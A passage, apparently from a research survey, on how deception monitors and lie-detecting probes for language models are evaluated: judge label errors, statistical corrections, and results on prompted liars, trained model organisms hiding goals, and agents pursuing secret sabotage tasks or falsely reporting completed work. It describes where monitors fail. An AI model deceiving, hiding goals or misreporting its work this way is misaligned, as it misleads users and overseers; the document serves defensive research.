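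The same problem should arise with monitors, though this is an inference. A text monitor and a judge are both language models that read a transcript and decide whether it is deceptive. If a developer uses the same model and instructions for both, the monitor will get a nearly perfect score whatever its true recall. A judge from a different developer won't match the monitor exactly but may still make many of the same mistakes.

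### Judges in deception datasets

Most large deception datasets already depend on judges. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to make them lie. The researchers first labelled the examples using simple signs, such as a model changing its answer under pressure. They then gave GPT-5 the transcripts and the full facts of each case, and about 25% of the labels changed.

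Most of the changes were in settings where a model might agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The first labels had counted every answer that moved toward the user's opinion as a lie, but a hint about that opinion sometimes changes an answer at random. In a related setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

The new labels may be better, but there is little evidence that the judge is accurate. The researchers chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with one human annotator, who had labelled at most ten transcripts for each type of lie. It matched the annotator on 53 of the 65 transcripts (82%). For factual lies it matched on eight out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The judge was also instructed to count omissions and misleading truths as lies, although the study defines a lie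 as a statement the model knows is false. Hopkins and colleagues say they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used language-model judges both to select the transcripts in their FIBS dataset and to estimate how many labels were wrong. They started with 455,899 transcripts, and a filter based on language models left 208,145, from which they drew the final set. They then had Claude Fable 5 check random samples from each of the 28 families of data against a detailed rubric. They sampled each family until they could say with 95% confidence that Fable 5 would dispute at most 5% of its labels, though one family narrowly failed this test. GLM-5.3 replaced Fable 5 on transcripts that Fable 5's safety filters flagged.

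The overall error rate of 0.74% therefore measures how often one judge disagrees with labels that other judges had already accepted. A mistake shared by all the judges would go undetected in both steps, so it would not raise the estimate. The rate also applies only to contextual falsehoods, which a judge can recognise from the transcript.

Cooney and colleagues also used a judge, a model trained to be helpful without refusing, to audit the Harm Pressure labels. The audit found an error rate of 30%, and manual spot checks of the source questions found a comparable rate.

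The judge disputed the reference answer in 34% of the supposed lies. If the models had answered honestly in all of those cases, a perfect lie detector would flag only the other 66%. But the judge can be wrong too. In another team's version of the dataset, it marked 15 questions as potentially ambiguous and called only one label outright incorrect, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was right.

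### What a 1% error rate does to recall

Suppose a judge reads the 98,300 transcripts that neither monitor flagged, 20 of which are deceptive. Its sensitivity, or recall, is 95%, and its specificity, the share of honest transcripts that it labels honest, is 99%. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, but it also labels about 983 of the 98,280 honest ones deceptive, so it labels about 1,002 transcripts deceptive in total.

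Adding these to the 80 positives that people found among the flagged transcripts gives 1,082. Monitor A caught 60 of the 80, so its recall appears to be 60/1,082, or 5.5%, when it is really 60%. Monitor B's recall also appears to be 5.5%, so the comparison between them is still correct. A judge can therefore rank monitors correctly while underestimating their recall by a factor of eleven.

The same judge would introduce little error on the 1,700 flagged transcripts, where positives are more common. It would report about 92 positives there instead of 80, and A's measured recall on that pool would be 72% instead of 75%.

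### Correcting the judge's count

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct its count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With N transcripts,

true positives = (reported positives − N × (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every transcript were honest. The denominator is how much each deceptive transcript adds to the expected count, here 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The result is (1,002 − 983)/0.94, or about 20, which is correct, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity.

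| Assumed specificity | Subtracted false alarms | Estimated positives | A's estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1,081 | −84 | None, since the estimate is impossible |
| 99.0% | 983 | 20 | 60% |
| 99.1% | 885 | 125 | 29% |

To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 honest transcripts, which would take 760 hours of reading. Even then, the estimate could fall anywhere in the table's range. If the error rates were known exactly, the number of false alarms would still vary by chance, giving the estimate of 20 a standard deviation of about 33.

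The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new transcripts as on those used to measure its error rates. This assumption is doubtful when the type of deception changes. In experiments by Cooney and colleagues, a judge based on GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 95% or more on prompted lies from two Qwen models, but 82% on the organisms trained from those models.

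Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids assuming fixed error rates. The judge labels every transcript, and people label a random sample. The evaluator then corrects the judge's total by the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the sample:

estimated positives = judge's total + (N/n) × (human positives − judge's positives, both in the sample)

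Here n is the size of the sample. The method assumes that the sample is random and the human labels are correct, but the judge can have any amount of bias. On average, the estimate is 20.

A bad judge makes the estimate noisy. A sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of the judge's false alarms, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate by about 33. The estimate's standard deviation is about 176, compared with 25 if the evaluator ignores the judge and scales up the human labels alone. A later version of the method, by some of the same researchers, gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly. The best weight here is about 2%, which helps only as much as adding about 50 human labels to the 3,000. The method is much more useful when positives are common, because the judge's correct labels then outnumber its false alarms.

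### Several judges and no answer key

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate assessors' error rates without knowing any true labels. It can be applied when several judges label the same transcripts.

1. Take the majority label for each transcript as a first guess.
2. Estimate every judge's sensitivity and specificity from those guesses.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each transcript is deceptive, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
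4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In principle, three judges are enough to estimate the base rate and each judge's two error rates. That makes seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible label patterns provide seven independent numbers.

The crucial assumption is that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. If they were, three judges like the one above would solve most of the problem. The chance of all three wrongly flagging a given honest transcript would be one in a million, so we would expect about 0.1 such errors in 98,280 transcripts. All three would correctly flag about 17 of the 20 deceptive ones.

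But suppose that all three judges also wrongly flag the same 500 harmless transcripts, perhaps discussions of how to hide a password. The method uses agreement as evidence that a label is correct, so it would estimate about 520 positives, and A's recall would appear to be 10%. Adding judges that make the same mistake would only make the estimate look more certain.

There is good reason to expect such mistakes. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that language models often agree more with each other than with people about relevance. When Nelson and colleagues ranked systems on the COVID-19 collection, the ranking based on GPT-4.1's labels had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels, but 0.69 with the ranking based on human labels.

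The deception labels from Hopkins and colleagues show the same pattern. For lies told in games, each of five judges agreed with the majority verdict at least 95% of the time, yet that verdict matched the human annotator's on only six of ten transcripts. Across all types of lie, the majority verdict matched the annotator's on 51 of 65 transcripts, two fewer than GPT-5 alone. These samples are small, but they do not support the assumption that judges err independently.

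### Sending the judge's positives to people

A judge that is too inaccurate to count deceptive transcripts can still help people find them. This one flags 1,002 transcripts, including 19 of the 20 deceptive ones. That is one in 53, compared with one in 4,915 before filtering. People could read all the flagged transcripts in about 20 hours. The evaluator would then know of 99 deceptive transcripts, and A's recall on these would be 60/99, or 61%.

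| Method for the 98,300 unflagged transcripts | Transcripts people read | A's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample finds no positives | 3,000 | 34% to 75% |
| Accept the judge's labels | 0 | 5.5% |
| People check the judge's positives | 1,002 | At most 61% |
| The same, and a random sample of the rest finds no positives | 4,002 | 31% to 61% |

The random sample in the last row is necessary because nobody has checked the judge's negatives. By the rule of three, up to 97 positives could remain among them. Assuming that the judge's sensitivity is 95% would narrow the range, but the evaluator would need evidence for this from positives like those in the traffic. So the judge greatly improves the search for positives, which also improves the upper limit on recall, but it improves the lower limit only slightly.

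Human errors matter less after this filtering. If people wrongly confirm 1% of the judge's 983 false alarms, they add about ten false positives, and A's measured recall becomes 55%. The same error rate across all 98,300 transcripts would add 983 false positives, as many as the judge did, and make the recall figure just as wrong.

Assessors should not see the judge's verdicts, which can influence them. When the TREC assessors saw UMBRELA's grades before editing them, the mean τ within a topic was 0.72, compared with 0.55 when they worked independently. The two conditions used different topics, but Upadhyay and colleagues also suggest that seeing the grades anchored the assessors. Mixing the judge's positives with some of its negatives would keep assessors from guessing its verdicts.

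### Lies that the text doesn't show

All of these corrections fail if neither the judge nor the human assessors can recognise the deception. This happens, for example, when a model makes false claims about its own internal states and they see only the text.

Suppose monitor A is a text monitor, monitor B is a probe, and the 20 positives that only B catches are introspective lies. A judge reads every flagged transcript and mislabels these 20 as honest, but makes no other mistakes. The labels contain 60 positives, so A's measured recall is 100%, B's is 67%, and B's precision falls from 6% to 4%. These are the same figures as when assessors read only A's flags. Reading B's flags as well would normally correct the pool bias, but here it makes no difference. If a developer trained B on these labels, B would learn not to flag the lies that only it had caught.

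The statistical corrections don't reveal the problem either. Suppose ten of the 20 positives that both monitors missed are introspective lies. The judge finds 95% of the other ten, but flags the introspective lies no more often than honest transcripts. It flags about 992 transcripts in total, from which the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates ten positives instead of 20. Prediction-powered inference would also average ten if the people labelling the sample saw only the text. Several text-only judges would agree that the introspective lies were honest, and the Dawid-Skene method would treat that agreement as strong evidence of honesty.

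Soboroff's exception suggests fixing this by giving the judge information that the monitors lack. When Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled denials by model organisms, they told the judge each organism's hidden goal. For politically sensitive questions, they chose a judge that didn't share the Chinese models' censorship. In both cases, the judge could recognise falsehoods that a text monitor might accept.

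On real traffic, developers may have such information for a few suspicious cases, for example when a later investigation establishes what an agent did. But they don't know what hidden goals a new model might have acquired, so they can't tell a judge what to look for.

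## What have tests of deception monitors found, and how far do the labels explain the results?

Published results for deception monitors range from almost perfect to worse than chance, sometimes for the same probe. The tests differ in their probes and subject models, but also in where the positive examples came from, who labelled them and what counted as a negative example.

### The 2025 probe and its threshold

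Many later tests repeat or adapt a linear probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in February 2025. The label for each factual statement in the training data was the instruction to be honest or to deceive, so labelling took no judgment. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe ignored the last five tokens so that it couldn't learn whether the finished statement was true.

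The test sets consisted of the model's own replies in situations where it might deceive. It played characters with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, or deliberately underperformed in safety tests. AUROCs exceeded 0.96 on such sets, and the main result was a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat replies, not on honest replies in the same scenarios.

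The reported 96% recall on the role-playing set depended on how the threshold was set. The paper described a threshold that flags 1% of replies, which requires averaging the token scores within each reply and finding the value that 1% of these averages exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and took the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold set on whole replies, recall fell to 73.2%.

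A lower recall means the corrected threshold was higher. This is slightly surprising, because averages vary less than single tokens, but short replies could explain it. For example, a calibration set might have 98 replies of 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two replies of five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 would flag only ten of the 19,610 tokens, far less than 1%, but it would flag both short replies, which are 2% of all replies. The threshold would have to rise to 3 to flag no more than 1% of replies.

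Wrong labels did not contribute to this error, and the error didn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that small choices, such as which layer the probe reads, could change recall a lot.

### The same design on other lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the default version of this probe on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the original study's Llama 3.3 70B. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on one game, but only 0.374 on the part of MASK where the model knows the relevant facts. In the game, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the model lies by claiming the opposite of its established self-description.

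Random labelling errors can't produce a result below chance, because they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The probe scored 0.374, so it must have responded to something that was more common in the answers labelled honest. Smith and colleagues question whether role-played answers in MASK are lies. If they aren't, the labels are wrong in a consistent direction, which could be part of the explanation.

The researchers also trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices mattered. The wording of the two training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK set from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best wording for each dataset gave a mean AUROC of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice used the test labels. A single wording chosen in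 advance on separate examples averaged 0.721.

In nine of the ten datasets, probes trained directly on that dataset separated the labels with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell the two groups apart, but that information may have differed between datasets and may have had nothing to do with deception.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) also found large differences between kinds of lies. Its collection covers both prompted and trained lying. The 2025 probe and a classifier based on follow-up questions both had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the collection's settings.

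The labels in those settings have different weaknesses. In the instructed setting, a reply is labelled a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This is fairly strong evidence of lying, although the system prompt also differs between the lies and the honest answers. The reference answers are disputed for 34% of the Harm Pressure replies labelled as lies. Even if all of those replies were honest, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 0.83, so such errors alone couldn't reduce a good detector to chance. Label errors could do so in the settings with model organisms. If an organism doesn't believe the opposite of what it says, none of its denials is a lie, and a perfect detector would flag none of them and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

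### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to remove that ambiguity with their 13 organisms, whose written reasoning includes the hidden belief. They compared four detectors on these organisms and on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

The first detector was the 2025 probe with the corrected threshold. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". The third checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the suspected lie. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and the reasoning. All four tended to do better on prompted lies when the subject model was more capable.

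The table compares prompted lies from the organisms' base models with lies from the organisms themselves. The figures are medians, except for the judge's first entry, which gives its results for the two base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
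| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge with reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | | |

The judge scored 0.82 partly because the researchers had discarded every denial whose reasoning didn't show the belief. Its results on prompted lies also suggest that it relies heavily on written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. The 2025 probe scored 0.84 and 0.77 on the same models, so the ranking of the two detectors reversed.

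The 2025 probe's performance collapsed partly because of its threshold. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen trained lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But its threshold was set on ordinary chats and didn't suit these conversations, so its decisions were hardly better than chance.

Wrong labels could account for much of the fall in the two probes' AUROC, but not for all of the results. If sincere denials scored like the honest answers, the formula for mislabelled positives implies that 39% of the supposed lies would have to be sincere to lower the 2025 probe's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. The share would have to be 32% to explain the Did-You-Lie probe's fall and 72% to explain that of the unrelated questions. All three detectors were scored against the same labels, so a single error rate would have to fit all three, and none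 does. With 32% sincere denials, the unrelated questions would still have had an AUROC of about 0.79, well above the observed 0.62.

A further experiment by Cooney and colleagues avoids the doubt about training. They gave an ordinary Qwen model a system prompt that stated the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing this, so the evidence for the belief was in the context. The 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it evidently can't detect this kind of denial well even when the label is sound. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its poorer results on the trained versions probably come from the training. The training may have changed the model's activations or taught the model to deny something it doesn't believe.

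### Why a later study found the opposite

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that their probes worked well on most of the same organisms. They compared their main probe with the Did-You-Lie probe, reading some of the earlier results off a graph.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's answers about which country a city is in, then "did you lie?" | 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, mostly written by other models |
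| Probe | One layer, one token | Small transformer over six layers and every token of the last exchange |
| Subject models | Organisms on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Organisms on Qwen 3.6 only |
| Positives | Denials whose reasoning shows the belief | Denials whose reasoning shows the goal |
| Negatives | Honest answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Honest denials of other organisms' goals |
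| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| AUROC on four AuditBench designs | About 0.74 | 0.91 |
| AUROC on Gender Secret | About 0.83 | 0.95 |
| AUROC on Maths Sandbagger | About 0.74 | 0.70 |

The more complex probe seems to explain much of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on their own data, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the worst layer, the larger training set gave no improvement over the Did-You-Lie probe. At the best layer, 0.11 of the gap is left to be explained by the training data, questions, negatives and base models together, and the researchers didn't separate their effects.

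The written reasoning may also have helped the probe, which scored 0.94 on transcripts that still contained the organism's reasoning, where the goal was stated. The Did-You-Lie probe may have had less information, because its question comes in a new turn, when Qwen's chat format normally drops earlier reasoning. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added a question about truthfulness, the first probe's median score for the seven organisms was 0.90. Its score on the two Gender Secret organisms was about 0.82, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe's.

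The two studies' results also look closer when compared by decisions instead of rankings. Without the reasoning, the median recall on these seven organisms was 37% at a false positive rate of 2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is rough because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the organism's own honest answers, which is easier than setting it on ordinary chats. On the organism that promotes itself, recall was 17% even though the AUROC was 0.90.

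A probe could also do well in the later test by recognising the subject the organism was trained on, because every lie concerns the organism's own goal and every honest denial used as a negative concerns some other goal. The Bird Labs organism offers a way to check this. It has its goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, so it can honestly deny the same goal under other prompts.

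With enterprise customers, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free-tier customers the same denial appears to be true, so an ideal lie detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the probe's was 0.745. Something about the question or the training raised the scores even without a lie. At its threshold, though, the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, compared with 94% of the enterprise denials, so the topic alone can't explain its success on this organism, the only one of the eight with such a control.

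A much simpler method did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.91 over all eight organisms, the same as their main probe. At a false positive rate of 2%, its recall was 39%, compared with 40% for the probe. The organisms may therefore be easier to expose than a model that hides its goal more thoroughly.

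### Agents with a hidden task

In SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which agents had a hidden task, but they also needed to know when each agent began to pursue it. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps one at a time. Once it marked a step as serving the hidden task, that step and all later steps in the run counted as positive. Earlier steps, and every step by an agent without a hidden task, counted as negative.

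The strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987. A sceptic might suspect that they only detect the secret instruction in the agent's system prompt, which the text monitors couldn't see. The counts for the largest Qwen agent allow a check. Of its 16,896 negative steps, 11,021 came from honest runs and 5,875 from before the agent started on its hidden task. A probe that only recognised the instruction would rank positives above all of the first group and do no better than chance on the second. Its AUROC would be

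(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83

The probes did much better than that, so they must respond to something that changes during the run. It could be the harmful action, or it could be how far the run has progressed, because positives come later in a run than negatives from the same agent.

The labelling rules removed some hard cases. The researchers left out 12 of the benchmark's 26 scenarios because their individual steps are difficult or impossible to label. They also dropped runs in which the judge marked no harmful step. For the agent Kimi K3, this excluded 20 of 274 successful attacks, all of them in a task about allocating money to charities. It excluded almost no runs for the largest Qwen agent.

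At a 1% false positive rate, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of that agent's positive steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. The strongest commercial models weren't a fair comparison. Its provider's safety filters caused Claude Opus 5.5 to refuse to score about half of the positive steps. Counting these refusals as "not flagged" makes its AUROC no better than chance, although a refusal is itself a sign of something suspicious.

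*AgentDecept* tested probes on agents that nobody had told to deceive. The agents did everyday tasks in simulated applications under some pressure, such as a notice from a manager or a failing tool. One agent used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all. Three votes by Gemini 3.8 Flash decided whether a report contradicted what the agent had seen and done.

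The probe for such false reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught seven of the 37 positive runs (18.9% recall) when the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1%. At a 5% rate, it caught all 37. AUROC can be high while recall at 1% is low because an average positive ranks below only about six of the 295 negatives, but the stricter threshold has to lie above nearly all of those six. With so few positives, the true recall at 1% could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%.

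Recall is per run, but the false positive rate is per neutral turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean an alarm in about 15% of honest runs. But if the AUROC compares whole runs, a value of 0.979 means that at most 2.6% of negative runs exceed the threshold used for the 1% rate. In that case, false alarms must cluster in a few runs, or the calibration turns must differ from the test turns.

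The negatives for this probe seem to include two runs with other kinds of deception, since the test of all three kinds together has 39 positives and 293 negatives. The researchers also took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts written by Gemini, so the probe measured how a second model represents a false report while reading it. This may be enough to detect false reports when the evidence is in the transcript, but it can't show what Gemini believed.

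### Other differences between positives and negatives

In each of these tests, something besides deception separates many of the positives from the negatives. The last column is an inference from how the researchers built the sets.

| Test | Positives | Source of the labels | Negatives | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues | Replies under prompts to lie | The prompt, after a check that the model knows the answer | Replies to the same questions under prompts to be honest | The prompt |
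| Organisms, Cooney and colleagues | Denials of the trained behaviour | The training, with a filter on the reasoning | Answers about behaviours the organism lacks | Subject of the question |
| Organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denials of the organism's own goal | Claude Haiku 4.5, told the goal, and a monitor of the reasoning | Denials of other goals | Subject of the question |
| SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues | All steps from the first harmful one | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Earlier steps and honest runs | Secret instruction, position in the run |
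| *AgentDecept* | Reports that contradict the record | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Other judged runs | Often a failed action |

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much such differences matter for eight earlier probes. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each model answered each question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, checked the answers, and the first author then checked them by hand. The researchers used the false answers as positives and the true ones as negatives.

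At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test of compliance, they asked for an answer in square brackets and compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. A probe that treats disobedience as dishonesty will flag the correct sum. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

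| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, instruction version | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| 2025 probe, role-play version | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat probe | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe went from good to much worse than chance, even though the answers were the same. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, probably because its training data paired a truthful and a false reply under every prompt, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. But it did worst of all on the compliance test. The truthful replies in its training data repeat information from the system prompt and the false ones contradict it, which may have trained the probe to detect contradictions of the prompt.

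Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so its perfect score on the compliance test is expected. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

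These results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a part. Smith and colleagues would hesitate to call a model's statements lies when it is playing a flat-earther. Labeling answers by whether they contradict the character's beliefs instead flips every label and changes the Did-You-Lie probe's score from 0.328 to 0.672. A developer who wants to catch false statements and one who wants to ignore fiction would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same scores.

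Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a game where nobody has to judge the labels. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either. With rivals they are always opposites, and therefore

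AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to keep the truth out of its activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The bit was also written in the prompt, and the probe may have only detected a copy of it.

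Retraining a probe for each condition can be similarly misleading. With one system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under a different prompt and not retrained had 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate in conversations with allies, so a test on honest conversations couldn't have shown which one to trust.

Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains any published failure, such as the score of 0.374 on MASK. But it does mean that a score below chance is weak evidence that a model has hidden what it knows. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer needs labelled examples in which the truth and the expected answer differ. These examples take no effort to get in the game, but in real traffic they are the cases of deception that are hardest for developers to find.

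## How should two monitors be compared on incomplete labels?

A developer choosing between monitors A and B doesn't need to know how many deceptive transcripts each one misses. A transcript that both monitors flag counts equally for both, and so does one that neither flags. Only the 1,400 transcripts that exactly one monitor flags can separate them. If a is the number of positives that only A flags, b the number that only B flags, and P the number of all positives, then

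A's recall − B's recall = (a − b) / P

The sign of the difference depends only on a and b. At 50 transcripts an hour, reading 1,400 takes 28 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 2,000. In the invented traffic, each side contains 20 positives, so the monitors tie. P affects only the size of a lead. If A led by ten positives and assessors knew of 80 in total, its lead in recall would be at most 12.5 percentage points, because P can't be smaller than 80.

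Since A and B each flag 1,000 transcripts, whichever catches more positives also has higher precision and fewer false alarms. This may not hold when one flags more than the other. If B flagged 2,000 transcripts and caught ten more positives than A, someone would have to decide whether ten positives are worth reading another 1,000 transcripts. Setting both thresholds to flag the same number avoids that decision.

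### How much a tie proves

The monitors tie exactly on these 100,000 transcripts, but one might do better on new traffic of the same kind. The usual test for such paired data is McNemar's test, published in 1947. If the monitors are equally good, a positive that only one of them catches is equally likely to be A's or B's. The evaluator therefore calculates the probability that a + b fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as a and b did.

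With 40 such positives, the split has to reach 27 to 13 before that probability falls below 5%. A would then have caught 67 of the 100 positives and B 53, a gap of 14 points, so the test can easily miss a difference of ten. The observed split of 20 to 20 is consistent with a true share for A from 34% to 66%, so either monitor could lead by up to about 13 points in recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of eight points, the evaluator would need about 194 positives that only one monitor catches, which would take roughly 485,000 transcripts of traffic and 6,800 labels.

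Testing both monitors on the same transcripts also reduces the margin of error, but only if they tend to catch the same positives. Here the margin on the difference in recall is about 12 points, compared with 14 if each monitor were tested on a separate set of 100 positives. If both monitors caught the same 55 positives and each caught five that the other missed, the margin would be about 6 points.

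The test accounts for chance, but not for mistakes or disagreements about labels. Under assessor X's labels, A and B split the 40 positives evenly. Assessor Y counts misleading omissions but not lies told in role-play, and under Y's labels A has 34 and B has 6. Fair coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries. An evaluator who had only Y's labels would therefore report very strong evidence that A is better.

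### Reading the most informative items first

Carterette and Allan (2005), in *Incremental Test Collections*, used the same idea to compare search systems with fewer labels. They gave each unjudged document a weight, initially the difference between 1/rank in one system's list and 1/rank in the other's, and had assessors read the documents with the highest weights first. Labeling a document that only one system ranks at the top may help a lot in deciding which system is better. Labeling a document at the same rank in both lists doesn't help, so two identical systems would need no labels.

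On the TREC-4 and TREC-6 collections, this method ranked all the submitted systems with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.9 against the official ranking, using about 95% fewer judgments. On TREC-3, the same saving gave a τ of 0.87. However, simple pooling can achieve much of this saving. On TREC-6, the method reached a τ of 0.900 with 3,649 judgments, while pooling the top five documents from every system reached 0.899 with 6,652, 91% fewer than the official 72,270.

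Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman (2006), in *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, gave the method a firmer basis and a rule for when to stop. They rewrote the difference between two systems' average precision as a sum over pairs of documents:

difference = (1/R) × Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if document i is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and R is the number of relevant documents. The sum includes each document paired with itself. For each system, a pair contributes one divided by the rank of whichever document is lower in that system's list, and cᵢⱼ is the first system's contribution minus the second's. An evaluator can be certain which system is better once its lead on judged documents exceeds everything the unjudged ones could take away. Since that may require a lot of reading, the method stops earlier:

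1. Estimate how much each unjudged document could change the comparison if it were relevant, and if it weren't.
2. Have an assessor judge the document with the greatest expected effect.
3. Treat every document that is still unjudged as having a 50% chance of being relevant, and calculate the probability that each system is ahead.
4. Stop when that probability reaches 95% for one of them.

Six annotators tried this on eight search systems and 60 new topics. They made 2,200 judgments in two and a half hours. Judging a pool of the top 100 documents from each system would have required 18,537. Their ranking matched the systems' order on 200 older topics, except that the two weakest systems swapped places. The average confidence across pairs of systems was 96%.

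The 50% assumption does little harm when assessors have reviewed both systems' results to a similar extent, but it would badly distort a comparison of monitors. Suppose assessors have read only A's flags. The method would count half of B's 700 unread flags as positives, giving B 350 against the 20 that only A caught. B would come out better with near certainty, although the two are tied.

*Robust Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Carterette, 2007) found this kind of overconfidence in comparisons of search systems. Carterette collected relevance judgments while comparing two systems, then reused them to compare ten. Comparisons given 95% to 99% confidence were right only 70.4% of the time. He then estimated each unjudged document's chance of being relevant from how the systems had ranked it and how reliable those systems had been on judged documents. With these estimates, comparisons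 in the same confidence range were right 93.4% of the time.

An evaluator could use which monitors flagged an unread transcript, and how often their other flags proved right, to estimate the chance that it is deceptive. But if a new monitor catches a kind of deception that the older ones miss, the estimates would be too low for transcripts containing it.

### Sampling for the difference

Instead of reading in a fixed order, an evaluator can draw transcripts at random, with higher chances for those that matter to the comparison. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, worked out the best chances for this purpose. Each document's chance should be proportional to

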